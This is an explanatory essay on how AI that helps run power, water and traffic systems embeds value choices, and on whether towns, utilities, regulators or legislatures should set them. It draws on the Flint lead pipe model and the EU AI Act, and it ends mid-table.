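# Specifying community values and rights in AI that runs critical infrastructure, and who should set them

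## How AI runs infrastructure, and where values enter

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity, water, heating, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger life or basic services. Computers have helped run these systems for decades. In recent years, utilities and city agencies have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) that forecasts demand, sorts alarms, adjusts pumps and air blowers, and times traffic signals. Operational AI controls a physical service or directly advises the people who control it, unlike the AI that the same organizations use for office work.

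Every such system has settings, and in a shortage the settings decide who goes without. If a grid operator has to cut power to some customers so that the whole grid does not fail, a list somewhere determines which streets go dark first. Communities have views about such lists, and some of those views amount to claims of right. To specify values and rights is to find out what those views are, write them down in a form that an engineer can test, and build them into the system. Someone also has to decide whether the town, the utility, a regulator or a national legislature gets the last word on each. (Disputes over where companies may build data centers are a different matter, since there AI is a customer of the grid and here it helps to run it.)

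### Operational technology and its levels

Engineers call this equipment operational technology, or OT. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. The definition covers building management and fire control systems as well as power stations. The basic unit is a loop in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller (the software that turns measurements into actions) compares it with a target and moves a valve or switch, and the sensor measures again. In a wastewater plant, the sensor might measure the oxygen in a tank, and the controller might adjust the speed of the blowers that push air through the tank.

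Supervisory systems, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sit above the loops. On a power grid, they continuously gather voltage, frequency and load readings from sensors, switches and meters and send them to the control room, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Specialists use the Purdue Model to sort all of this into numbered levels. The table below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

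| Level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | A source of data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
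| 3: Site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of data from the plant |

A water example belongs near the bottom of the table. Rockwell Automation, a supplier of industrial controls, describes a pilot with the water agency EMWD at its San Jacinto Valley reclamation plant in California. Air blowers there run under a standard control formula, which staff ordinarily tune by hand. The AI application learned the current state of the process and retuned the formula as conditions changed, "with minimal staff intervention". (This is the vendor's own account.)

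The power example is at a higher level, in the control room. aLLarMa, a tool from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, lets operators ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data, and ranks the alarms by urgency (EPRI, 2026). The functions EPRI lists only inform the operator and do not operate switches.

Traffic signals are the oldest and most automatic case. Two adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS, retime the lights in many cities as traffic changes. Both are older than today's machine learning. CISA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for machine learning, language models and agents, but they also count statistical modeling and algorithmic calculation as AI techniques.

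### What the nine agencies advise

The agencies observe that predictive models, which learn from past readings to estimate a future one, are typical at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typical in the business systems at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can give a plausible but false answer, and its engineers usually build in some randomness, so it does not always give the same response to the same question. Alarm assistants like EPRI's show that the division between the two kinds of model is already loose. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's similar tool, which runs an AI model on the utility's own premises.

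CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it when AI acts directly. They recommend safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that create points at which a person steps in. Operators should also set in advance the level of performance below which the plant returns to a fallback state, a simpler, pre-tested way of running the system without AI, using either conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which would make a manual fallback much less useful. Contracts with vendors should specify when the operator can switch AI features off.

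All of this is voluntary and sensible, but the list of people who should govern such a system leaves out those who rely on it for water or power. It includes senior leadership (the chief executive and the chief information security officer), technical experts and cybersecurity teams, as well as AI vendors where oversight requires them. A fictional worked example, in which a company considers AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator, has the same gap. Its stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners. The project counts as a success if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and equipment effectiveness rises by 10 percent.

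The agencies set out to cover safety and security, and they define safety as physical safety, so it is reasonable that their cybersecurity manual doesn't settle who should be served first. But a utility could follow the manual fully and still run a controller that sends every shortage to the same neighborhood.

### What AI controls today

Regulators are still finding out how much AI does in these systems. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every AI use in their operations and their policies for governing it. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the commission's concerns include algorithmic bias and lack of transparency as well as cyberattacks. The uses the commission already knew of were mostly analytical. Utilities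 use AI to model outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyze drone footage for vegetation management. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, reported using AI in customer service, inspections and mapping.

This fits the wider pattern in the power sector. According to the consultancy Verdantix's *Market Insight*, adoption is accelerating in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but security, regulatory and operational risks limit it in real-time autonomous control. California's grid operator is piloting a generative AI platform, starting with outage management. Industrial News' *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* presents this as the first deployment of its kind by a US grid operator. Researchers are trying to go further. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a "co-pilot"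 that runs several kinds of grid analysis in response to conversational requests. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports a broader shift from models that forecast or optimize toward language-model agents that use other software and carry out multi-step tasks. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes its work as a first step for the companies that run high-voltage networks, though that work concerns simulation studies rather than operation of the live grid.

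AI's role in water systems varies. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes machine learning at plants across the United States as an aid to operators' awareness and states that automation is not the purpose. The California blower pilot went beyond aiding awareness. So does a commercial product for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration, described in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. The product uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

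*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, transport safety and communications networks, and that adoption is outrunning the safeguards. A model failure at a bank may cause an unneeded fraud alert, the paper notes, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water. This assessment sounds a little ahead of the deployments described above, most of which do not control anything directly. But the two accounts are compatible, because operators can come to depend on a forecast or an alarm ranking long before they let software operate equipment. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time. They also think changes are cheap now but will become prohibitively costly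 once the models are embedded.

For anyone writing a specification, it matters that advice carries value choices too. A tool that ranks alarms affects which fault an operator looks at first, and so which customers get attention first. It also matters that automatic control predates AI, and that people chose its settings too. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* notes that many portions of the grid already divert power around problems, or trip protective devices, with no immediate human intervention.

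### Objectives, constraints, thresholds and missing data

Suppose the designers of a traffic signal on a busy main road give it one aim, to keep vehicle delay as low as possible. Vehicles lose time at each change of lights, as one stream stops and another starts, so the signal does best by holding the main road on green for long stretches. The time pedestrians spend waiting to cross does not affect its score, so they can face long waits even if nobody intended that.

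US practice has also worked roughly this way. The National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022) reports that engineers have traditionally timed signals to minimize motor vehicle delay, with little attention to people walking or cycling, and calls the resulting loss of safety and mobility an unintended consequence. Adaptive control does not fix this by itself. NACTO's *Signal Cycle Lengths*, a design guide from an association of US city transportation officials, warns that adaptive control can lengthen the signal cycle and make conditions worse for everyone who is not driving.

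A controller's objective is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, and it is the most visible place where values enter. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers on reinforcement learning for groups of signals and found only two whose objective took account of anyone outside a private vehicle, such as pedestrians. They then built a controller that counts delayed people instead of delayed cars, whether those people are walking, driving or riding a tram, and tested it in simulations of a Melbourne corridor. In the first scenario, pedestrians waited over five minutes on average under fixed timing plans built around vehicle volumes, and about 77 seconds under the new controller. Part of that gap comes from the fixed plans' rigid timing, not just the objective, since those plans also delayed vehicles more.

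The new objective counts each traveler once, but a total over all travelers can hide a very bad outcome for a small group. On this corridor, people in vehicles far outnumber people on foot, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why their controller favored vehicle flow. In the same scenario, a rival controller got pedestrians across after 46 seconds but caused much longer delays for vehicles. In another scenario, with traffic close to the road's capacity, two versions of the head-counting controller produced total delays within about 8 percent of each other, yet the average pedestrian waited 63 seconds under one and 267 seconds under the other.

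A constraint is a limit that the controller may not violate, even when doing so would improve its objective. Traffic signals have long had constraints. According to NACTO's guide, US rules require a WALK indication of at least seven seconds. The guide also recommends setting crossing time from the width of the street and a walking speed of 2.5 to 3.5 feet per second. The choice of speed is partly a judgment about whom the street is for, because a plan that assumes the faster speed leaves less time for the old and the very young. The guide notes that some of them may be unable to cross in a single cycle.

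A threshold is the reading at which a system changes its behavior, for example by raising an alarm, cutting a line or handing over to the fallback state. Setting one means balancing the risk of acting too readily against the risk of acting too late, and the two errors often harm different people. In the agencies' generator example, an alarm that goes off too easily leads the owner to replace a part too soon, which is the only risk mentioned. An alarm that goes off too late means a breakdown, and if the generator feeds the public grid, customers bear some of the harm. An owner that considers only its own costs will probably tolerate more missed failures than the customers would.

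A controller also cannot account for what it never measures. A traffic signal that detects vehicles but not pedestrians cannot serve pedestrians well, whatever its objective. Newer sensors have gaps too. Zhang and colleagues mention Bluetooth scanners as one way to count people on foot, but a scanner would presumably miss anyone not carrying a suitable device, a group in which small children are likely to be overrepresented. A system that learns from historical data can have the opposite problem and absorb more than anyone intended. The company behind the water product described above told WaterWorld that its system indirectly learns from the staff's operating choices during its initial training on a plant's past records. The software therefore starts from the operators' habits, whether they kept a generous safety margin or cut corners to save on chemicals, even though no written setting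 specifies those habits.

A grid operator keeps the frequency near its nominal figure because everyone loses if it drifts, and no town meeting is needed to establish that. An engineer might fairly object that calling this a "value" stretches the word too far. One way to decide where to spend effort is to change a setting, on paper or in simulation, and see whether one group's losses shrink while another's grow. If everybody gains or loses together, the setting still reflects a value, since somebody judged that a stable supply is worth its cost, but hardly anyone will dispute it and it can be left to the engineers. If losses move from one group to another, choosing the setting means choosing who bears them, and technical skill alone does not qualify anyone to do that.

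### Values, rights, preferences and legal duties

People who work on such choices use several words loosely that need keeping apart, because each belongs in a different place in a controller.

A preference is what a particular person would choose. A driver may want a longer green light, while a pedestrian wants to cross now. Preferences vary and change often, and leaving one unmet is usually not unjust. A value is something a community holds to be worth protecting or promoting, such as reliability, fairness between districts, or walkable streets. Values can outlast momentary preferences and even conflict with them. For example, a driver may vote for safer crossings and still dislike waiting at the red light. Because values compete and come in degrees, they usually enter the objective as weighted quantities.

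A right is a claim that a person or group holds against others and that is not supposed to give way to small gains for the majority. Suppose a woman walks slowly and needs the full crossing time. If the designers of a traffic signal treat her need as one more preference, drivers' preferences will outweigh it every time on a busy road. Accepting her need as a right would naturally mean making it a constraint, so that the signal does not change until she has had time to cross, however many cars are waiting.

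A legal duty is whatever a statute, regulation or license obliges the operator to do, regardless of local opinion. Examples include the seven-second WALK indication and the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for systems that meet its own definition of "high-risk". Duties also become constraints, but neither the operator nor the town can relax them. They overlap only partly with rights, because a lawful minimum can be too low for the people it is supposed to protect, such as a slow walker crossing a wide avenue, and a community can recognize a claim that no legislature has written down.

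Sorting mistakes do harm in both directions. A survey can measure quite well how many minutes of outage residents would accept for a lower bill, but it cannot show that a neighbor on a home ventilator should bear the outage. If every strongly felt preference becomes a constraint, the constraints will eventually conflict, most likely when there is too little power or water to meet them all. The controller then has no permitted action, and unless its designers have specified in advance which constraint yields first, a software default or whoever is on shift will decide.

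## Local or central: deciding who sets which value

Suppose a town wants its power controller to keep electricity on for people who use home ventilators when supply runs short. Someone has to work out what the controller should do and whether the town is entitled to decide that. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates these into first-order and second-order choices. First-order choices are about how to define particular values, measure them and build them into the system. Second-order choices are about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process.

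In a talk on the same framework, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh lists the first-order choices that developers face: what counts as a value, which population to ask, how to measure the answers and how to combine them when they conflict. She argues that each choice rests on an assumption about what would make it legitimate, which developers rarely state or defend. She is discussing general AI models, but a utility can do the same by accepting a vendor's default settings, which lets the vendor make these choices without anyone having decided that it should.

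A state official could write an excellent list of protected customers for a city, and the city could still fairly object that it should have written the list itself. A council with the right to decide can also decide badly.

The usual starting point is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level of government able to make it well. The European Union uses it to divide work between itself and its member states. But in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the economics of multilevel government, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) describe subsidiarity as mainly a legal and political concept that may not clearly assign decisions to levels of government on economic criteria. People who accept the principle can still disagree about which level is able to make a decision well.

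### The case for local control

A local operator may know that a pumping station serves a dialysis clinic, while a national database lists the clinic as an ordinary commercial customer. The economist Wallace Oates (2002) bases a general argument on such local knowledge in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*. He points out that a central agency has trouble finding out what people want in each place, and that even an agency that knew would face political pressure to treat every place alike. He recommends providing each service at the lowest level of government whose territory covers both the benefits and the costs.

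Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem makes the argument for local control precise enough to check with arithmetic. Suppose two towns each want to cap the disparity ratio for their poorest district, which is the share of its demand that the district loses in a shortage, divided by the share that everyone else loses. The first town wants a cap of 1.0, so that the district never loses a larger share than the rest of town. The second wants a cap of 2.0, perhaps because its old wiring makes even sharing expensive. If a town's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the cap it wants and the cap it gets, a uniform national cap of 1.5 leaves each town with a gap of 0.5 and a dissatisfaction of 0.25. If each town sets its own cap, both have a dissatisfaction of zero.

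Local choice is therefore better as long as neither town's choice affects the other. A spillover is an effect of one community's choice on people outside it. If separate caps make a shared substation harder to run, local choice is better only while the resulting loss to each town stays below 0.25. This threshold depends on how much the towns disagree. If they had wanted 1.4 and 1.6, each town's loss under the uniform cap would have been only 0.01, and a spillover of 0.02 would have been enough to make the national rule better.

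The theorem assumes that a central body must impose one number on everybody. Software weakens that assumption, since a controller can store a separate cap for every town. A well-informed and fair central body could then respect local differences and also account for spillovers. The remaining argument for local control is Oates's doubt that such a body exists. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which the center can treat districts differently. If one district's representative holds power at the center and the service has no spillovers, the other district gets nothing.

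Spillovers can sometimes strengthen the case for local choice. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that when local governments would spend more on a service than the center would, stronger spillovers can narrow the center's advantage, because neighbors also benefit from the extra spending.

The arithmetic assigns each town a single preference, which is a more serious problem for anyone concerned with rights. Most of the second town's residents might be happy with its cap of 2.0, while people in the district that would lose power are horrified by it. Comparing towns using the theorem doesn't show whether a majority has voted to put its shortages on a minority.

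Evidence from Bolivia and Norway suggests that local control makes public spending follow local demand. Agrawal and colleagues cite a Bolivian reform that gave localities larger grants and more say over investment, after which investment matched local needs more closely. When Norway relaxed its rules on how localities divided their grants, spending began to respond to local demand. Both studies concern where the money went, which is only one part of service quality.

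Nepal's irrigation canals offer evidence about local and central control of a physical system. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom worked with Wai Fung Lam and others to compare canals that farmers built and governed themselves with canals that a government agency ran. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), gives results for 229 systems, about four-fifths of them farmer-run. About 14 percent of the farmers' systems were in poor physical condition, compared with 46 percent of the agency's. The agency may have had harder sites, since canals were not assigned at random. But Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) controlled statistically for site differences and still found that the farmers' systems did better on physical condition, water delivery and crop output.

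Ostrom and Roy Gardner suggested one reason in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993). Farmers at the head of a canal can take water first, but where the intake is made of brush and stone, they need the labor of farmers at the tail to rebuild it every year. This gives the farmers at the tail bargaining power. A permanent concrete intake saves everyone work but removes that power. Automation could plausibly have a similar effect on people whose cooperation a utility no longer needs. Still, these are mostly small systems whose users can watch one another, and nobody can watch a regional grid that way.

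Another argument for local control is consent. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, objects to a few companies deciding what it means for AI to follow human values. Tang argues that societies differ in their histories and priorities, and that there is no principled reason to think a small group can decide for all of them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds the technical objection that the common method of training models on human feedback fits them to average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

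Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to a flood of AI-generated scam advertisements in 2024. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. A group of 447 people who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation then deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament passed new laws within months with unanimous support, and Tang reports that the advertisements were gone by 2025.

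This is good evidence that ordinary people can help settle a technical policy quickly. It is weaker evidence for local control, because the result was national legislation. It also concerned fraud, which nearly everybody opposes, and a plan for power cuts has to name people who will lose something. The example does show that a central decision need not be a closed one. (Who should take part in such a process is a separate question from which level of government should run it.)

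### The case for central control

All the generators on an interconnected grid share one frequency, so a mistake in one utility's territory can cut off people several states away. On August 14, 2003, power lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had failed, and the operators did not know it for more than an hour. The blackout spread through eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

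The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) had already written reliability rules for the industry, but compliance was voluntary. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its final report (2004) that companies had broken several of them. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. The US Congress did so in 2005. The federal energy regulator put NERC in charge of the standards in 2006, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007.

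Tree trimming is a local task, but its neglect in Ohio helped cause the 2003 blackout, which cut power to people in New York and Toronto who had no vote there. In terms of Oates's theorem, the spillover far outweighed any plausible difference in preferences between the places. The blackout is a strong reason to set central standards on matters that can bring down the whole grid. It is not a reason for a central body to run each utility, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 did not create such a body.

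Economies of scale are a second argument for deciding at a larger level. Checking that a controller behaves safely in rare emergencies probably costs about as much for a utility with 5,000 customers as for one with 5 million, and the small utility may have nobody on staff who can do it. The larger level could be regional rather than national. Shani and Reingewertz model three tiers of government and find that a regional tier can handle spillovers between neighboring localities. For example, a shared water authority may be enough for a dozen towns on one river.

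Rights are also an argument for central standards, independent of physics or cost. If a ventilator user has a right to power in an emergency, it is hard to see why that right should end at a municipal boundary. Local protection for the poor can also undermine itself. Oates notes that a locality that redistributes aggressively risks attracting poorer residents and driving away the richer ones who pay for it, which discourages local governments from redistributing. He concludes that central government has a basic role in helping low-income households. If only one town guaranteed a minimum supply to people who could not pay their bills, it would face a milder form of the same problem.

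Finally, a few landowners or a dominant employer may find a town council easier to control than a national legislature. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee examined this risk in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), using a model in which interest groups try to influence elections at both levels. They found no general rule about which level is easier to capture. It depends on such things as how well informed voters are, how well organized the interest groups are, and how competitive elections are at each level. A group of regions can also take control of the central government and favor themselves. Capture therefore needs to be checked in each case, for example by asking who sits on the utility's board and whether anyone outside it reads the settings.

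### Flint under state, local and federal control

A single water system, in Flint, Michigan, provides evidence on most of these arguments. The city used an AI model, dropped it and then had to use it again.

Michigan law allows the state to appoint an emergency manager for a city in financial trouble. Voters threw out one version of the law in 2012, and the legislature passed another within weeks, according to Bridge Michigan's report on an official task force's findings. Flint had four emergency managers between 2011 and 2015. In April 2014 the city stopped buying water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. The managers alone had the power to make that decision, and they made it to save money. Nobody treated the river water to prevent corrosion, so it ate away the deposits lining the old pipes, and lead got into the tap water.

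Residents complained from the start about the water's taste and smell. In March 2015 the city council voted 7–1 to go back to Detroit's water. The vote was not binding, and the emergency manager, Jerry Ambrose, rejected it, saying Flint could not afford the change. The terms of a state loan also barred the city from returning without state approval. Flint switched back in October 2015.

The task force held the state's environmental agency primarily responsible, as it should have required corrosion control. The governor's office had relied on incorrect information from that agency and the state health department, according to Michigan Public (2016). The federal regulator was also slow to act. A task force member quoted by Connecticut Public (2016) said the US Environmental Protection Agency did not intervene for almost a year.

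An elected council might not have prevented the disaster, since some of Flint's elected leaders supported and even celebrated the switch to the river. But if the council's vote had been binding, the exposure would probably have ended about seven months sooner.

The city then had to replace its lead service lines, which connect buildings to the water main, but it did not know where they were. Officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in a basement. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared the city's records with pipes that crews had actually seen. Of 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines, only 1,115 had copper along the whole line. So the researchers, who had begun working with the city as volunteers in 2016, built a machine-learning model that used property data, old records and water tests to estimate the chance of a hazardous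 pipe at each address.

Each dig gave the model new data. Digging only where crews expect lead produces a skewed sample, so the researchers also asked for cheaper inspections elsewhere, chosen to reduce the model's uncertainty. The model ranked a home with a hazardous line above a home without one about 92 percent of the time.

In 2017, when the model guided most of the work, crews dug at 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, or 70 percent. The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM to speed up the work. In 2018, through mid-December, crews dug at 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15 percent. These figures come from Alexis Madrigal's investigation for *The Atlantic*, which Route Fifty reprinted as *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

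Each replacement costs much more when few digs find a hazardous pipe. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, give the contractors' prices as $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds nothing to replace. If *r* is the share of digs that find a hazardous pipe, each replacement costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*r* − 1) dollars. That is about $6,300 when *r* is 70 percent and $22,000 when it is 15 percent.

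Alan Wong, AECOM's manager on the project, gave Madrigal some of the reasons the company had set the model's predictions aside. The handover had gone badly, with no overlap between the old and new teams. The city administration also wanted work in every council district, so that no council member could complain of being left out. Residents were asking Mayor Karen Weaver why crews had worked on a neighbor's house and skipped theirs, and she ordered digs at every house on selected blocks. Wong also doubted that people in Flint would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe, which was reasonable after what officials had told them about the river water.

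Part of the fall in the hit rate would have happened anyway, because the 2017 team had worked in the areas with the most lead and the city had fewer lead lines than early estimates suggested. But plenty of lead remained where the model predicted it. From January to August 2018, crews dug at only 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found lead at 156 of them. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 and found lead at 46. Webb and colleagues report 1,565 digs that year in the five most excavated voting precincts and 74 in the five with the highest predicted share of lead.

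Webb and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they developed the model and a company, BlueConduit, now promotes their method. But they took the counts from public data that a court settlement required. They also say that AECOM had their predictions, whereas Wong told Madrigal that his firm had received only a heat map.

The settlement came out of a lawsuit that a group of local pastors, the resident Melissa Mays, the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) filed in January 2016. NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* recounts that the state agreed in March 2017 to provide $97 million for the pipes. In early 2019 the plaintiffs used the settlement to bring the model back, and the city had to dig first at the addresses where the model put the chance of lead highest. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* (2019)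 put the number of these addresses at up to 5,200, NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) at about 4,500, and a later court order at about 4,000.

The hit rate on the list rose to 64 percent in 2019, according to BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019), a summary of local press coverage. Crews also dug at many homes that were not on the list, and found hazardous lines at only 3 percent of them. In all, crews had replaced lines at 1,413 of the 3,863 homes where they had dug that year by the time of the article, or about 37 percent. Bringing back the model therefore delivered only part of the benefit that the 64 percent figure suggests.

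In 2020 the city tried to use probability in the opposite way, to skip two neighborhoods with 180 homes, mostly built since the 1990s, because lead was unlikely there. The judge refused. Crews had already dug at eight homes in those neighborhoods and found three that needed new lines, and the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the 180. For anyone writing a specification, the more important part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) is its holding that the likelihood of finding lead affects only the sequence of the work and does not excuse the city from doing it. Every eligible household was entitled to an inspection, and the city could use the model only to decide which homes to inspect first.

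NRDC and its partners went back to court six times. The court held the city in contempt in March 2024, and the state took over the settlement's remaining work and finished it in 2025. Crews removed the last known active lead line on July 31, 2026. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) puts the final count at about 31,930 addresses excavated and 11,600 lead lines replaced, with another 1,380 cut and capped. To enforce this protection, the city also disconnected water at properties whose owners refused an inspection.

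Flint is weak evidence for leaving these decisions to any one level of government. The state controlled both the decision about the water and the agency that was supposed to police it, and when both went wrong, no one in the city had the power to stop them. Once the city controlled the digging, it tried to be visibly fair by sending crews to every ward and to every house on the selected blocks. Households that still had lead pipes waited longer as a result. Nobody seems to have asked residents whether they would wait longer for a check on a probably safe pipe so that a neighbor's lead pipe could be removed sooner. The remedy came through a federal court, but only because local people and their lawyers kept going back to it.

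### Assigning each setting to a level

Flint's pipe program combined several decisions that different bodies could have made separately: whether to inspect every home, which homes come first, and how to dig. Most of a controller's settings can be split in the same way, and splitting them is the first step. The next is to ask five questions about each part.

1. Who outside the community gains or loses? Engineers can change the setting in a simulation and trace the effects. If outsiders would bear a serious loss, the decision belongs to the smallest body that covers everyone affected. If outsiders would gain, the community can keep the decision and the wider body can pay part of the cost, which is the standard remedy that Agrawal and colleagues describe.
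2. Could the setting deprive someone of a thing that nobody should go without, wherever they live? If so, the wider body sets a minimum, and communities may add to it but not subtract from it.
3. Do communities actually want different things? Where they do, the choice should be local. Where they don't, a shared default saves everyone the trouble of choosing.
4. Who has the skill and the data? If a town lacks engineers, a regional body can lend it some without taking over the decision.
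5. Can people undo a mistake? A town can try out a setting that it can reverse next week. A change that could cause permanent harm needs approval from a second body, and at least one body close to the people affected should be able to stop it.

A large spillover or a basic right justifies limiting local choice, even when residents feel strongly about it, but a shortage of skill does not. The table applies the questions to four settings.

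| | Grid frequency protection | Order of power cuts | Pedestrian waiting time | Water quality limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on outsiders | Very large | Small, if the town's total cut is fixed | Small, except on through roads | Some, downstream |
| Basic right at stake | Yes, if the grid fails | Yes, for users of medical equipment | Yes, time to cross safely | Yes, safe water |
| Differences in what people want | Hardly any | Large | Large | Small on safety, larger on cost |
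| Skill and data | Grid operator | Local utility | City traffic staff | Health scientists for the limit, local staff for the pipes |
| Reversible? | Often not | Inconvenience yes, deaths no | Delay yes, injuries no | Lead exposure no |
| Wider body decides | When to cut and how much | Each town's share, protected customers | Minimum crossing time | Minimum standard |
| Community decides | Which circuits, within those rules | Order among everyone else | Longest acceptable wait | Stricter limits, how to meet them |

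Frequency protection cuts off customers automatically when generation falls too far behind demand. A town that opted out would leave its neighbors to make up the difference, or put the whole grid at risk, so the grid needs common rules for when to cut customers off and how much demand to cut. A region can still sometimes set stricter reliability rules for itself. The 2005 US law lets New York State do this, provided that its rules do not make supply less reliable elsewhere.

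The same condition makes local additions workable in planned power cuts. Suppose a region has to shed 100 megawatts, and ten equal towns must each shed 10. One town decides to spare every circuit that serves a school or a care home. It can make that choice itself as long as it still sheds 10 megawatts from its other circuits, because its own residents then bear the extra cuts. If it shed nothing, each of the other nine towns would have to shed about 11. Drawing up the protected list also takes local knowledge. Utilities usually cut whole circuits, so sparing one ventilator user can mean sparing the entire street, and a home battery may protect that person better than an exemption.

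Pedestrian waiting time is the most local of the four. A city can shorten the longest wait, count the complaints from drivers and bus passengers, and reverse the change within a week. The time a slow walker needs to cross does not depend on local opinion, so a national or state minimum crossing time makes sense. Towns that share a main road will need to agree on the signals along it.

Water quality rules already set a central minimum that local authorities can add to. The US federal action level for lead, above which a utility has to respond, is 15 parts per billion, and Michigan has applied a tighter limit of 12 since 2025, according to the State of Michigan's *ICYMI* (2026). *Tobin Meets Oates* (2013) models people who care that everyone gets a decent level of a particular service, and compares several ways of dividing responsibility for it. For a relevant range of such preferences, the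 most efficient was a common central minimum that localities could exceed with their own money. Towns too poor to add anything get only the minimum, so its level matters most to their residents.

Overlapping authorities can catch one another's mistakes, as the court eventually did in Flint, but they can also blame one another. Michigan's governor called the crisis a failure of local, state and federal government, and the task force objected that this spread the blame evenly when most of it belonged to the state. A specification can guard against this by naming who decides each setting, who must approve it and who can halt it. For example, the city might propose a change of water source and the state regulator approve the corrosion treatment in writing, with either able to order a return to the old supply.

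## What the law fixes and what it leaves open

A town may find that it lacks the authority to answer some of those five questions. European law sets many requirements for the safety of infrastructure software but far fewer for how an operator should share out a shortage. The United States has few rules written for infrastructure AI, so what a community there may decide depends mainly on who owns its utility.

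### When the EU's AI Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 EU member states, bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for the uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. If a vendor sells pump-control software to a water company, the vendor is the provider and the water company is the deployer.

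Infrastructure software can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as railway equipment. It can also qualify under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Much depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that must all hold: the system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed services, and the organization using it must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive on resilience.

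A safety component has to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by reducing risks of physical harm or property damage. It might detect a dangerous condition or supervise another safety system. The draft excludes systems that merely support, inform, organize or optimize, and those used only for cybersecurity.

Because of the condition about critical entities, the same software could be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. The vendor may not know which customers are critical entities, since operators don't have to tell vendors their status. Instead of disclosing its status, an operator can write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract, and a small utility could apparently do the same.

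The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
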